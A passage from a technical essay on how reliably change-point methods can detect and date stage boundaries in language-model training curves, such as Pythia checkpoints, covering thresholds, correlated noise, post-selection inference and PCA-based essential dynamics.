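√(2 ln(n/r)) + √(2 ln m)

where r is the distance to the nearest other change. The first term keeps noise from triggering false alarms. The second makes it unlikely that any of the m changes happens to coincide with unfavourable noise and goes unnoticed. If the changes are evenly spaced and the analyst wants all of them, m is close to n/r and the requirement doubles. They also prove that when many evenly spaced changes fall short of this level, a procedure with a 5 percent false-alarm rate has only about a 5 percent chance of finding them all.

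Constants matter more here than in most statistical theory. Mistakenly using √(3 ln n) instead of √(2 ln n) gives the correct threshold for a series of length n^1.5, so an analyst with 154 checkpoints would be applying a threshold suited to about 1,900 checkpoints.

### A count for 154 checkpoints

If Pythia's 154 checkpoints are treated as evenly spaced, a simple threshold for detecting several changes is √(2 ln 154), or 3.17. A jump of one noise standard deviation reaches this energy when √(r/2) = 3.17, which gives a spacing r of about 20 checkpoints. At that spacing, the run can hold six boundaries and is slightly too short for a seventh. If the jumps are twice as large, r drops to about 5 and the run can hold 29.

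These figures are too generous because when a change's energy equals the threshold, C has only an even chance of exceeding it, since noise lowers C as often as it raises it. For a 90 percent chance, the energy must be 1.28 higher, at about 4.46. Jang and Walther's formula for finding every boundary is also stricter than the simple threshold. The table compares the three requirements for evenly spaced boundaries.

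| Requirement | Jump of 1σ: checkpoints per stage | Boundaries | Jump of 2σ: checkpoints per stage | Boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy of 3.17 (even chance for each boundary) | 20 | 6 or 7 | 5 | 29 |
| Energy of 4.46 (90 percent chance for each) | 40 | about 3 | 10 | 14 |
| Jang and Walther's formula for all boundaries | 27 | 4 or 5 | 11 | 13 |

The formula in the last row describes very long series and omits a small safety margin, so it requires less than the 90 percent rule when the jumps are small. Real counts would be lower still, because a threshold of 3.17 allows too many false alarms and would have to be raised. Even among 154 independent noise values, there is a 21 percent chance that at least one falls beyond the threshold, and a scan of every window and split would make about 600,000 overlapping comparisons. Verzelen and colleagues suggest setting the threshold by simulating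 pure noise.

Going by the table, an analyst can hope to find around four stage boundaries in a single curve from a Pythia run if the jumps are about the size of the noise. Finding fifteen would require jumps at least twice as large. Reducing the noise helps as much as enlarging the jumps. Averaging four runs with different random seeds would halve the noise and turn a 1σ jump into a 2σ jump, as long as the change came at the same checkpoint in every run.

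### Many small changes among a few large ones

Theories such as the quantization model predict a few large steps in the loss and a long tail of small ones. Earlier guarantees for wild binary segmentation and similar methods required every change to have high energy, so they did not cover this case. Verzelen and colleagues proved that their penalised fit finds the high-energy changes even when the series contains any number of undetectable ones, and they conclude that many tiny changes do not make the large ones much harder to detect.

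In training curves, small steps can limit this conclusion, because the energy of a large change depends on the distance to the nearest other change, however small. If the tail of small steps includes one at every checkpoint, each large step has a formal spacing of 1, and the guarantee covers it only if the jump is very large. Isolated small steps nearby would hardly affect the averages on either side, so a scan could well find the large step anyway, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Small steps in the same direction are a bigger problem, because together they form a slope.

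An analyst who expects many boundaries may also prefer to tolerate a few false ones. Davis and Walther (2026), in *An Optimal False Discovery Rate Controlling Procedure for Changepoint Detection*, developed a method that limits the expected share of reported intervals that contain no change. To find K changes, each needs an energy of about

√(2 ln(n/K)) + √(2 ln K)

This threshold is lower than Jang and Walther's when K is larger than the distance to the nearest neighbouring change. With evenly spaced boundaries, K must exceed roughly √n, or about 12 for 154 checkpoints. For 20 boundaries, the jump needed falls only from about 2.6 to 2.3 noise standard deviations. For five boundaries, Jang and Walther's threshold is lower.

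### Dating a change

Once a change has enough energy to be detected, the error in its date is of order σ²/Δ² checkpoints. Verzelen and colleagues proved that their method achieves this order and that no method can improve on it. The error doesn't depend on the length of the series or the distance to the next change, because moving a boundary by d checkpoints reassigns only d measurements from one stage to the other, and only those measurements help decide between the two dates.

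The same reasoning gives a rough size for the error in the estimated date. When an analyst compares the true date with one d checkpoints away, the evidence for the true date grows in proportion to d, while the noise in that evidence grows in proportion to √d. The two are equal at d = 4σ²/Δ², where the wrong date still fits the data better about one time in six. For a jump of one noise standard deviation, this distance is four checkpoints, or 4,000 steps on Pythia's regular grid. It is sixteen checkpoints for a jump half that size and one checkpoint for a jump twice that size. The probability of much larger errors falls exponentially with their size.

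Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz explain why some error is unavoidable. Finding a change point means choosing among step functions, one for each possible position of the change, and neighbouring step functions are almost identical. With 154 checkpoints, the step after checkpoint 77 and the step after checkpoint 78 have a correlation of 0.987. No method can always pick the right one unless the noise vanishes or the jump becomes very large.

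Saving checkpoints more often helps, provided the noise stays independent from one checkpoint to the next. The error in locating a change point stays the same when measured in checkpoints, so saving the model twice as often halves the error in training steps.

The spacing needed for detection and the dating error are both proportional to σ²/Δ². Two equal jumps in one series must be about 20σ²/Δ² apart to reach the simple threshold, while a typical dating error is a few times σ²/Δ². If both changes can be detected, their order is therefore seldom in doubt. This does not hold when the changes are in different series. Suppose a measure of some internal structure jumps, the loss on a task that may depend on that structure jumps three checkpoints later, and each jump is about as large as the noise. Both jumps are easy to detect because each series has only one, but their dates are too uncertain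 to establish which came first.

### Many measurements at once

An analyst can also track thousands of token losses or output probabilities at once and look for times when some of them jump together. With p of these series, or coordinates, each change has a size Δ and a sparsity s. The size is now the square root of the sum of the squared jumps across all coordinates, and the sparsity is the number of coordinates that jump.

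Pilliat, Carpentier and Verzelen (2020), in *Optimal multiple change-point detection for high-dimensional data*, found how the threshold depends on p and s. At a fixed false-alarm rate, a change at distance r from its nearest neighbour is detectable if

rΔ² ≥ cσ² [ s ln(1 + (√p/s) · √ln(n/r)) + ln(n/r) ]

where c is a constant they do not pin down. (The left side is the squared energy, up to a factor of at most two and the noise variance.) They also proved that this formula has the right form. If the changes only have to meet a similar condition with smaller constants, then for every method there are arrangements in which it gets the number of changes wrong at least a quarter of the time.

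In the first of the formula's three cases, the number of coordinates p is less than about 2 ln(n/r), and the requirement is the same as for a single series, apart from constants. For stages of 20 checkpoints in a run of 154, that limit is about four coordinates, so tracking a few measurements together makes changes almost no harder to detect.

With more coordinates, a change is dense if s is larger than √(p ln(n/r)), and the required rΔ² then grows as √p. The natural test sums the squared C of every coordinate and compares the total with p, its average under pure noise. The required rΔ² grows as √p because the total's standard deviation under pure noise is √(2p).

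When fewer coordinates jump, the change is sparse, and a test that concentrates on the coordinates with the largest values of C works better. The required rΔ² is then roughly s ln(p ln(n/r)/s²) + ln(n/r), which grows only logarithmically with p. For 10,000 tokens and stages of 20 checkpoints, the border between sparse and dense changes is at about 143 tokens. One of the sparse tests compares the number of coordinates above a given level with the number expected from noise alone, so it requires the exact distribution of the noise. When that distribution is unknown, Pilliat and colleagues can guarantee detection of changes near the border only at a somewhat higher energy.

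The problem is again easier if the series contains at most one change. Liu, Gao and Samworth (2019) derived the exact rate for that case in *Minimax rates in sparse, high-dimensional changepoint detection*. The rate has the same two regimes, with ln ln(8n) in place of ln(n/r).

Whether extra coordinates help depends on how many of them jump and in which directions. Suppose the losses on 10,000 tokens have independent noise, and 100 of them each drop by one noise standard deviation at the same checkpoint. The average loss then falls by a hundredth of a standard deviation. Averaging reduces the noise to the same size, so the change is equivalent to a 1σ jump in a single series and needs about 20 checkpoints on each side to reach an energy of 3.17. The sum of squares needs about 9 checkpoints on each side to reach a comparable level, 3.17 standard deviations above its noise average. An analyst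 who knew in advance which 100 tokens to average would see a jump of ten standard deviations and need only one checkpoint on each side.

If half of those 100 tokens got worse while the other half improved by the same amount, the average loss would stay the same, and adding checkpoints wouldn't make the change detectable in it. The sum of squares would be the same as if all 100 had moved in the same direction, because squaring removes the sign.

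The average is the better choice when all tokens improve together. If all 10,000 tokens drop by the same amount and each stage has 20 checkpoints, the average reaches the threshold when each token drops by 0.01 standard deviations, while the sum of squares reaches it at about 0.07. The sum of squares is less sensitive to a shared drop because it makes no assumption about direction, so its threshold has to allow for random movement in every direction.

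Coordinates that never jump only add noise, but how much they hinder detection depends heavily on the test. Suppose ten tokens jump, and the analyst increases the number tracked from 10,000 to a million without including any more that jump. The required energy term rΔ² then rises about tenfold for the sum of squares, but slightly less than doubles for a test designed for sparse changes. A large test set is therefore fairly safe when testing for a few strong jumps, but a poor choice when using the sum of squares.

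All of these comparisons assume that the noise is independent across coordinates. The token losses at one checkpoint come from the same weights and can fluctuate together. If they do, averaging 10,000 of them reduces the noise by much less than a factor of 100. Liu and colleagues extend part of their theory to correlated coordinates, mainly for dense changes, and *High-Dimensional Change Point Analysis for Temporally Dependent Data* (2026) develops tests for noise that is correlated over time.

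## How far can a boundary found in real checkpoints be trusted?

If a training run violates the assumptions behind these detection limits, a method can report a boundary with high statistical confidence even though the model just changed gradually or the measurement drifted.

### Gradual change

Suppose a measurement rises in a straight line over 154 checkpoints, by ten noise standard deviations in total. The line has no boundaries, but a step function can only follow it as a staircase. If the staircase has K equal stages, the total cost of a penalised least-squares fit, in units of the noise variance, is about

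A²n/(12K²) + 2(K − 1) ln n

where A is the total rise in noise standard deviations and n is the number of checkpoints. The first term is the squared error and the second is the Schwarz penalty. With A = 10 and n = 154 the cost is lowest at six stages, so the fit reports five false boundaries. Binary segmentation keeps halving the series and reports seven. Noise can change these counts slightly, but it won't bring them down to zero.

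More checkpoints make the problem worse. With ten times as many and the same noise at each, the best-fitting staircase has eleven false boundaries, because smaller differences in level become detectable. A long sigmoid also produces extra boundaries. If the same rise follows one sigmoid with a width of 10 checkpoints, the best fit has four or five boundaries for a single transition.

One alternative is a model in which the slope changes instead of the level:

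μ(t) = p + qt + Σₖ rₖ max(0, t − τₖ)

Here the curve bends at each τₖ, where its slope changes by rₖ. A straight line needs no bends. Two bends, roughly 25 checkpoints before and after the sigmoid's centre, fit the sigmoid better than five jumps do. Trend filtering fits such curves by penalising changes in slope, and *Valid Post-Detection Inference for Change Points Identified Using Trend Filtering* (2021) provides p-values and confidence intervals for the change points that trend filtering finds. However, a true jump appears as a short, steep ramp with a bend at each end.

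Smooth-transition regression models a change in level as a sigmoid and estimates the sigmoid's width from the data. A jump has zero width, so the confidence interval for the width indicates how abrupt the change was. If the interval runs from zero to half the length of the run, the data are consistent with both a jump and a slow drift.

Hidden Markov models, like step functions, can split gradual change into separate stages. They assign each checkpoint to one of a few states, each with its own typical measurements. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) fitted such models to 14 statistics of the weights, such as their average size and variance, using 40 runs with different random seeds for each task. They chose the number of states with the Schwarz criterion. They describe the learning dynamics on CIFAR-100, a standard image-classification task, as smooth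 and insensitive to the seed. The model still divided training into a chain of states, which all 40 runs passed through in the same order, and two measures of weight size rose at every step of the chain. Fitting separate states to a gradual increase in weight size would produce the same pattern.

The results on modular addition are more informative because the runs took different paths. Some went directly from the initial state to the final one, while slower runs passed through one or two others. A smooth trend shared by all runs can't explain that difference, but the difference doesn't prove that the moves between states were abrupt.

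Several measures that change together may also reflect a single gradual change. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* divided the output of a 3.6-million-parameter model into windows of 21 words, counted the correct and incorrect words in each, and tracked the dispersion of each count (the variance divided by the mean). The dispersion started near 1 and fell for correct words, while it rose towards 1 for incorrect words. The paper treats this "flip" as a sign of a phase transition.

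But if each word is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the dispersion is 1 − p for correct words and p for incorrect ones. The flip then follows from any rise in p, so it doesn't show how quickly p rose. The paper doesn't report a formal change-point test. It places the transition at epochs 230 to 250, where several measures turn sharply, but the growth in correct vocabulary speeds up over epochs 250 to 400. Fitting a smooth transition to p in each of the five seeds would give a width to compare with these estimates.

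### Correlated noise and drift

Each checkpoint inherits most of its weights' random fluctuations from the one before, so the noise in neighbouring measurements tends to have the same sign. The simplest model, AR(1), makes the noise at each checkpoint equal to ρ times the previous noise plus a new independent part. Over a long stage, the variance of an average is then larger than for independent noise by a factor of

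(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)

At ρ = 0.6 this factor is 4, so the CUSUM statistic C has a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1 when nothing has changed. It then exceeds a threshold of 3.17 at any one split about 11 percent of the time, compared with 0.15 percent for independent noise.

The usual estimate of the noise σ makes this worse. It uses the differences between neighbouring checkpoints, because a few jumps hardly affect most of those differences. Positive correlation makes the differences smaller, so at ρ = 0.6 the estimate is only 63 percent of the true σ. C then exceeds the threshold at about a third of splits.

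Correlation also limits the benefit of saving more checkpoints. Under this model, halving the spacing raises the correlation between neighbours from ρ to √ρ. At ρ = 0.6, a series of 154 checkpoints gives about as much information about a stage's level as 38 independent ones. Halving the spacing to get 308 checkpoints raises the equivalent number of independent ones to only 39.

If ρ is known, dividing C by the square root of the factor above corrects the false-alarm rate for long stages. Estimating ρ is harder, because a jump or slope left in the series looks like correlation. An analyst who leaves real jumps in will overestimate ρ and may then miss those jumps. Removing too many false jumps leads to an underestimate of ρ.

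Correcting for correlation matters because, in simulations, stronger correlation can produce more false change points. In *Two-stage data segmentation permitting multiscale change points, heavy tails and dependence* (2019), the method controlled false positives at ρ = 0.3 with a light penalty of (ln n)^1.1 and still found close to 90 percent of the true changes. At ρ = 0.9 it needed a penalty of (ln n)², about four times as large for 154 checkpoints. Wild binary segmentation with a Schwarz-type penalty reported too many changes under strong correlation. *A General U-Statistic Framework for High-Dimensional Multiple Change-Point Analysis* (2026) tested values of ρ from 0.2 to 0.6 and found that stronger correlation could add false peaks and made the coverage of its confidence intervals less stable.

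Other methods account for the correlation directly. *Multiple change point detection under serial dependence* (2020) develops one and compares it with several alternatives, including two that use self-normalisation. Self-normalisation divides the test statistic by a measure of variability computed from the same data. That measure grows with the correlation, so the analyst doesn't have to estimate ρ separately.

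Drift is a harder case, because the level wanders without returning. Suppose the level takes a random step at each checkpoint, with a standard deviation only a tenth that of the measurement noise. Over 154 checkpoints, the typical (root-mean-square) size of C at the midpoint is then about 4.6, well above the threshold, even though the level never jumps. The effect of drift grows with the length of the stage, so rescaling C by a fixed factor can't correct it, and the null model has to include the drift.

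A single bad checkpoint can create false boundaries too. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) traced a late spike in Pythia-1B to the readout at step 116,000, the matrix that turns the model's internal state into a score for each token. The spike disappeared with the next checkpoint's readout and didn't occur in the 160-million-parameter model, which suggests a fault in that one released file. In a penalised fit to 154 checkpoints, one measurement more than about 4.5 noise standard deviations from its neighbours becomes its own stage, with a false boundary on each side. Requiring stages to last at least two or three checkpoints makes this less likely.

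### Gaps between checkpoints

If two short transitions both happen between neighbouring checkpoints, the checkpoints can't show which came first, because the earlier one precedes both transitions and the later one follows both. Exact identifiability fails for that set of checkpoints, so reducing the noise doesn't help. If the transitions are 200 steps apart and the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, the chance that a checkpoint falls between the transitions is 20 percent.

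Pythia's 154 checkpoints were saved at step 0, every power of two from 1 to 512, and every thousandth step from 1,000 to 143,000. This leaves none between steps 256 and 512, as *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) notes. Researchers often use only some of the available checkpoints, which widens the gaps. The table shows the selections in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which compared Pythia with two generations of the Allen Institute's OLMo models. The token counts are approximate.

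| Model | Checkpoints used | First after step 0 | Tokens seen by then | Later spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 27 of 154 | Step 1 | 2 million | Mostly 10,000 steps |
| OLMo 2 7B | 18 | Step 1,000 | 4 billion | Doubling to step 512,000, then mostly about 100,000 steps or less |
| OLMo 3 7B, first stage of pretraining | 21 | Step 1,000 | 4 billion | Doubling to step 1,024,000, then 100,000 steps or less |

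Shirin Abkenar and colleagues tracked the probabilities of correct and incorrect word forms, such as "books" and "book" after "I love". In Pythia, the probabilities began to rise before the model had seen 100 million tokens and levelled off between 1 and 10 billion. One hundred million tokens corresponds to about step 48, between the checkpoints at steps 32 and 64. In OLMo 3, the first checkpoint after step 0 comes at about 4 billion tokens. Abkenar and colleagues note that OLMo 3 has no released checkpoints near the start of the rise, so they could not compare when the rise began in the two models.

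Gaps between checkpoints can also make separate breakthroughs seem simultaneous. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT, a model that fills in masked words, with three random seeds. The loss fell steeply over 20,000 to 30,000 steps, and during this period some attention heads began to focus on grammatically related words. Accuracy then rose on BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs, one grammatical and one not. The two changes were far enough apart to tell which came first.

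Breakthroughs in using contexts of different lengths were harder to separate. When Chen and colleagues suppressed the grammatical attention pattern, the model learned to use long contexts first and then progressively shorter ones. In ordinary training, it seemed to improve at all lengths at once. But that improvement came later in the run, when the researchers were saving fewer checkpoints, which they suggest may explain why it looked simultaneous. They also examined five public BERT runs, but the checkpoints were too far apart to time the sudden growth of the attention pattern.

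Their dating method also depends on the checkpoints. Like Kangaslahti and colleagues, they look for the moment of greatest acceleration, and they estimate missing values from neighbouring checkpoints. If this interpolation is linear, the curve can bend only at saved checkpoints, so the chosen date tends to fall on one. The method also returns a date for any curve, including a smooth one.

### Logarithmic and linear time

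A change can look abrupt when plotted against the step count and gradual when plotted against its logarithm, or the reverse. For example, in a 143,000-step run, an ability that grows as t/(t + 1,000), where t is the step number, would rise from 10 to 90 percent between about step 111 and step 9,000. That rise takes up 6 percent of a linear axis but 37 percent of a logarithmic axis starting at step 1. A second ability that makes the same rise between steps 80,000 and 120,000 takes up 28 percent of the linear axis but 3 percent of the logarithmic one.

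The shape of the curve also depends on the axis. The first ability follows a symmetric sigmoid on the logarithmic axis, but rises fastest at step 0 on the linear one. An S-shaped curve on a logarithmic plot is therefore weak evidence of a delayed burst of learning. The word forms that Shirin Abkenar and colleagues studied are a real example. The period from 100 million to 10 billion tokens takes up nearly 40 percent of a logarithmic axis for Pythia, but only about 3 percent of a linear one.

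Chen and colleagues tested whether the breakthroughs they observed depended on the choice of axis. They replotted their curves against the size of the weights, the distance from the initial weights, and the approximate length of the path the weights had taken. The sudden changes remained on all three axes, which counts against the optimiser simply having taken larger steps at those points.

Methods that look for jumps in level usually use only the order of the checkpoints, so relabelling the time axis doesn't change their results, but choosing different checkpoints can. Methods that look for changes in slope can also report a boundary that comes entirely from the saving schedule if they are run on checkpoint numbers. For example, Pythia's checkpoints are about a factor of two apart from step 1 to step 2,000, and closer together on a logarithmic scale after that. If a loss falls steadily with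 the logarithm of time, plotting it against checkpoint number gives an almost straight line that flattens after step 2,000, and a slope model could report a boundary there.

*The Ignition Index* (Rahbar, 2026) measures how abruptly information becomes readable from one layer of a network to the next. At each layer, a simple classifier predicts a property such as whether a sentence is grammatical, and the index is the steepness of a sigmoid fitted to its accuracy across layers. Rahbar used the PELT algorithm to look for changes in the index over 19 Pythia checkpoints, spaced roughly logarithmically. In the 410-million-parameter model, PELT found a change at step 256, where the mean index rose from 39.57 to 66.02. It found none in the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

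The jump at step 256 has nine checkpoints before it and ten from step 256 onward. The jump would have to be at least 1.1 times the noise to reach the simple threshold for 19 measurements, √(2 ln 19) or 2.43. Using all 154 checkpoints would help little, because the nine early ones would still limit the comparison and the threshold would be higher. Those nine also cover only the first 128 steps, when the model has learned very little. Rahbar reports that sigmoid fits often fail when classifier accuracy is close to chance.

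The larger model's index reached about 291 between steps 256 and 1,000, then fell to nearly zero at step 4,000 and stayed low. PELT detected no change in this model, and Rahbar suspects that the high values are artefacts of the sigmoid fit. When Rahbar repeated the measurement with shuffled labels, the average index fell from 113.1 to 11.8. This control supports the index as a measure of structure across layers but doesn't test the boundary in training. The change at step 256 is worth checking with more seeds, but it isn't yet an established transition, because each model size had only one run and PELT detected no boundary in the larger model.

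### Allowing for the search

If an analyst picks the split with the largest C and then tests it as if it had been chosen in advance, the p-value will be too small. *Post-selection inference for quantifying uncertainty in changes in variance* (Carrington and Fearnhead, 2024) describes this as using the data twice, first to find a change and then to test it.

Post-selection inference corrects for the search by comparing the observed difference between the averages on the two sides of the boundary only with differences from series in which the search chose the same boundary. The analyst varies this difference while holding the rest of the data fixed, reruns the search for each value, and keeps the values for which it still selects that boundary. With independent normal noise and no change, the difference follows a normal distribution restricted to those values. The p-value is the share of this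 distribution that is at least as extreme as the observed difference.

*Post-Selection Inference for Changepoint Detection Algorithms* (2018) developed such tests for binary segmentation and related methods. Early versions also held fixed the order in which the algorithm found the changes and the direction of each change. This simplifies the calculation but leaves less information for the test. *Improving Power by Conditioning on Less in Post-selection Inference for Changepoints* (2023) holds less fixed, which makes real changes easier to confirm.

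Searching for a boundary also affects where false ones appear and how large the changes seem. *Detecting A Single Change-point* (Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz, 2022) shows that when nothing has changed, false detections cluster near the two ends of the series. Values of C are strongly correlated near the middle but vary more independently near the ends, which gives them more chances to be extreme there. Setting a minimum stage length reduces the problem.

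Detected changes also tend to look larger than they are, because analysts measure only those that pass the threshold. In simulations by Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz with 100 observations and a jump of half the noise's standard deviation, the test found the change about half the time and overestimated its size by 62 percent on average. With 400 observations, the overestimate was 7.4 percent. The 67 percent rise in the Ignition Index, based on 19 checkpoints, may be inflated in the same way.

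Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, illustrate several of these problems. They trained one model on 100 million words and tested it on all 67 BLiMP categories, with 1,000 sentence pairs in each. At each checkpoint they calculated how much better the model predicted the grammatical sentences than the ungrammatical ones. They dated the change in this gap with CUSUM and the change-point detection library ruptures.

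Manna and colleagues' version of CUSUM compares the averages before and after each checkpoint but omits the square-root weight that accounts for the number of measurements on each side. Without the weight, noise produces the largest differences near the ends. In a series of 30 checkpoints, the difference in averages has twice the standard deviation when one side has only two checkpoints as when the split is in the middle. Manna and colleagues excluded a few checkpoints at each end, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

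The two methods gave very different dates. Of 23 categories in which the model ended training with the wrong preference, 22 had dates more than 2,000 steps apart. For one category, the CUSUM date was step 350 and the ruptures date was step 9,750. Manna and colleagues argue that a critical phase of learning culminates around steps 5,000 to 7,000, but none of the 23 CUSUM dates falls in that range, and 18 are at step 2,300 or earlier.

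They also report that categories in which the correct preference appeared late had significantly later CUSUM dates than categories that were correct from early on (p = 0.0011) or wrong both early and late (p = 0.0004). However, they grouped the categories by the sign of the gap early and late in the same run, so the grouping and the dates come from the same data. Ruptures gave the late group an average date of step 6,994, close to the averages of 6,234 and 6,798 for the other two groups. The finding that many wrong preferences appear early and persist is more secure than the timing because it doesn't depend on exact dates.

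When there are many candidate boundaries, Davis and Walther's false-discovery procedure can account for the search among them. It tests many short and long stretches of the series for a change, then uses the Benjamini–Hochberg rule to decide which results to accept. The rule sorts the m p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most αk/m, and accepts the k smallest as discoveries. Because the rule may fail when tests overlap, the procedure applies it to every possible set of non-overlapping stretches and combines the discoveries. At α = 0.1, on average, at most 10 percent of the reported intervals contain no change.

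The guarantee holds for some very heavy-tailed noise but requires independent observations, which neighbouring checkpoints often aren't. It also doesn't rule out gradual change. On a steady slope the level changes at every checkpoint, so every reported interval contains a change in the formal sense and none counts as false. Post-selection p-values for jumps have the same limitation, because the true averages on either side of a point on a slope differ. To claim an abrupt change, an analyst also needs to compare the jump with a gradual alternative.

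### Repeated seeds

A simple way to correct for the search is to train a second run with a different random seed. The analyst finds a boundary in the first run and calculates C at the same checkpoint in the second, where the usual threshold of 1.96 applies if the noise is independent. Subtracting one run from the other also removes the curve they share, so the analyst can use the difference to estimate the noise and its correlation.

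Agreement between seeds is strong evidence against a random false alarm but weak evidence that a change was abrupt. *PolyPythias* (2025) fitted hidden Markov models to statistics of the weights in repeated Pythia runs. For each model size, most changes of state came at about the same step across seeds, apart from two unusual runs of the 410-million-parameter model. But the seeds share a learning-rate schedule and a general trend, so discrete states fitted to a smooth curve would also have false boundaries in similar places each time. Agreement between runs can be complete, as in the 40 CIFAR-100 runs that went through the same chain of states.

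A real transition can also fail to repeat. In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), a model learning three-digit addition with the AdamW optimiser suddenly began to solve unseen problems after 1.5 to 2 billion tokens. With another random seed, it never did better than chance on those problems. Averaging the two runs would show a jump half as large, which occurred in neither run.

### Planted transitions

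Simulation can test how often the whole analysis reports boundaries where none exist. The analyst fits a smooth curve to a real run, samples it at the same checkpoints, and adds noise with the same size and correlation as the differences between seeds. Any boundaries the analysis finds in this simulated series are false positives, and the analyst can raise the threshold until they are rare enough. A second version of the simulation should include drift.

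The next step is to add sigmoids with known centres, widths and sizes, and count how often the analysis detects them. The detection rate depends strongly on width. A jump of one noise standard deviation, with 20 independent measurements on each side, has about a 50 percent chance of passing a threshold of 3.17 at its true location. If the same change follows a sigmoid with a width of four checkpoints, the difference between the averages on the two sides is about 27 percent smaller and the chance falls to 19 percent. A small gradual transition can therefore go undetected, while a large one can produce several boundaries.

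To measure resolution directly, the analyst plants pairs of transitions in simulated runs, moves their centres closer together and records how often the analysis finds exactly two events, dates each within an acceptable error and puts them in the right order. These three rates can start to fall at different separations, so the analyst should report them separately. The results depend on where in the run the pair is planted. On Pythia's checkpoint schedule, two short transitions 300 steps apart near step 300 have at least one checkpoint between them, but the same pair near step 100,500 can fall entirely between two checkpoints.

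## Does principal-component analysis of a model's outputs reveal stages or produce them?

Change-point tests require the analyst to choose a measurement in advance, and a poor choice can hide a real transition. Essential dynamics avoids this choice by applying principal-component analysis (PCA) to all of the model's outputs on a fixed set of inputs. Researchers have used the resulting plots to depict stages in training, but PCA of a random walk, which has no stages, produces much the same plots.

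### How essential dynamics works

The analyst runs every checkpoint on the same set of inputs. Each checkpoint's outputs form one long list of numbers. A language model scores every possible next token at every position, so with a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens, a single text of 1,024 tokens gives about five million numbers. Each checkpoint is then a point in a space with one dimension per number, and the training run is a path through that space.

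PCA subtracts the average over all checkpoints, then finds the direction along which the points vary most, called the first principal component (PC1). PC2 is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to PC1, and so on. A checkpoint's coordinate along a component is its PC score. Plotting a score against training time gives a curve, and plotting two scores against each other gives a two-dimensional picture of the path. The analyst usually smooths the scores before studying the path's shape.

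Suppose the outputs follow the sum of transitions introduced earlier, where transition k moves them in direction aₖ. If uⱼ is the direction of component j, the score on it is

constant + Σₖ (uⱼ · aₖ) g((t − cₖ)/sₖ)

Every score therefore mixes all the transitions, and in general no component corresponds to a single transition. However, K transitions produce at most K components, because the path moves in only K directions.

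The method comes from computer simulations of proteins. In *Normal Modes and Essential Dynamics*, Hayward and de Groot describe these simulations as notoriously hard to analyse. In 1993, Amadei and colleagues applied PCA to the positions of a protein's atoms over time. The leading components describe atoms moving together. These motions are often essential to the protein's function, which is why the method is called "essential dynamics", according to *Principal component and clustering analysis on molecular dynamics data*.

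### Stages and forms in two small transformers

In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) combined essential dynamics with the local learning coefficient (LLC). They studied a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters and a transformer with about 50,000 parameters that learned linear regression. The second model receives input-output pairs generated by a hidden linear rule and must predict the output for a new input.

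They found the stages with the LLC alone. To estimate it, they sampled many sets of weights near a checkpoint and measured how much higher the loss was on average:

LLC ≈ nβ · (average loss of the samples − loss at the checkpoint), with β = 1/ln n

where n is the number of training examples. At a minimum of the loss, a direction in which the loss rises as the square of the distance adds 1/2 to the LLC. A direction in which it rises as the fourth power adds only 1/4, and a direction that has no effect on the loss adds nothing. A rising LLC therefore suggests that the model is becoming more complex.

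They then fitted a smooth curve to the LLC and placed a boundary wherever its slope against the logarithm of time was within a set tolerance of zero. They acknowledge that the boundaries depend on the checkpoint spacing, the smoothing, the time axis and the tolerance. The theory also assumes that each checkpoint is at a minimum of the loss, which is generally untrue during training. They therefore justify the stages by checking separately what the models learned in each one.

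| Stage | Ends at step | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What changed | Form at step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Learns which token tends to follow which | none |
| Language 2 | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Learns common sequences of three and four tokens | 7,000 |
| Language 3 | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Some attention heads begin to focus on the previous token | none |
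| Language 4 | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Other heads learn to continue repeated sequences | 17,700 |
| Language 5 | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No significant change found | none |
| Regression 1 | 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Learns the best prediction that ignores the examples | 2,500 |
| Regression 2 | 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learns to use the examples | 34,500 |
| Regression 3 | 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Improves on typical inputs, worsens on extreme ones | 106,100 |
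| Regression 4 | 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | Continues to specialise in typical inputs | 168,900 |
| Regression 5 | 500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | Not described | none |

The last column comes from essential dynamics. A form is a particular arrangement of bends in the path, and defining it requires some geometry. The osculating circle at a point on a curve is the circle that fits the curve best there, and its radius is small where the curve bends sharply. A vertex is a point where this circle fits unusually well, typically because the curve bends most sharply there. For example, the parabola y = 1 − x² has a vertex at its top. Its squared distance from the point (0, 1/2) is 1/4 + x⁴, which hardly changes near x = 0, so the curve seems to orbit that point there. A cusp is a point where the curve's first and second derivatives are both zero, so the curve stops for an instant and can turn back sharply.

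Hoogland and colleagues looked at the path in the PC1–PC2, PC1–PC3 and PC2–PC3 planes. A form consists of a time and a point Q in the three-dimensional space of PC1, PC2 and PC3. At that time, the path must have a vertex or a cusp in all three planes, and in each plane Q must project onto the cusp or the centre of the osculating circle at the vertex.

Q also represents a set of outputs, so we can examine what a model with those outputs would predict. In the language model, the form at step 7,000 strongly favours starting a new word, and the form at step 17,700 gives extreme scores where the text repeats an earlier sequence. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that during such a period the model moves towards a simple rule that works on part of the data, then curves around it as it learns the exceptions. However, the form at step 7,000 closely resembles PC1, so its meaning may come from that component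 and have little to do with the bend.

The language model's two forms lie 500 and 700 steps from LLC boundaries. A random time in the run would have about an 11 percent chance of falling within 700 steps of one of the four inner boundaries, and two random times would have about a 1 percent chance of both doing so. This suggests that the two methods respond to the same events, although the 700-step tolerance was chosen after seeing the result. The other two inner boundaries have no matching form. The match is looser in the regression model, where one form comes 1,500 steps after the boundary at step 1,000, two come thousands of steps before a boundary, and the fourth lies well inside a stage.

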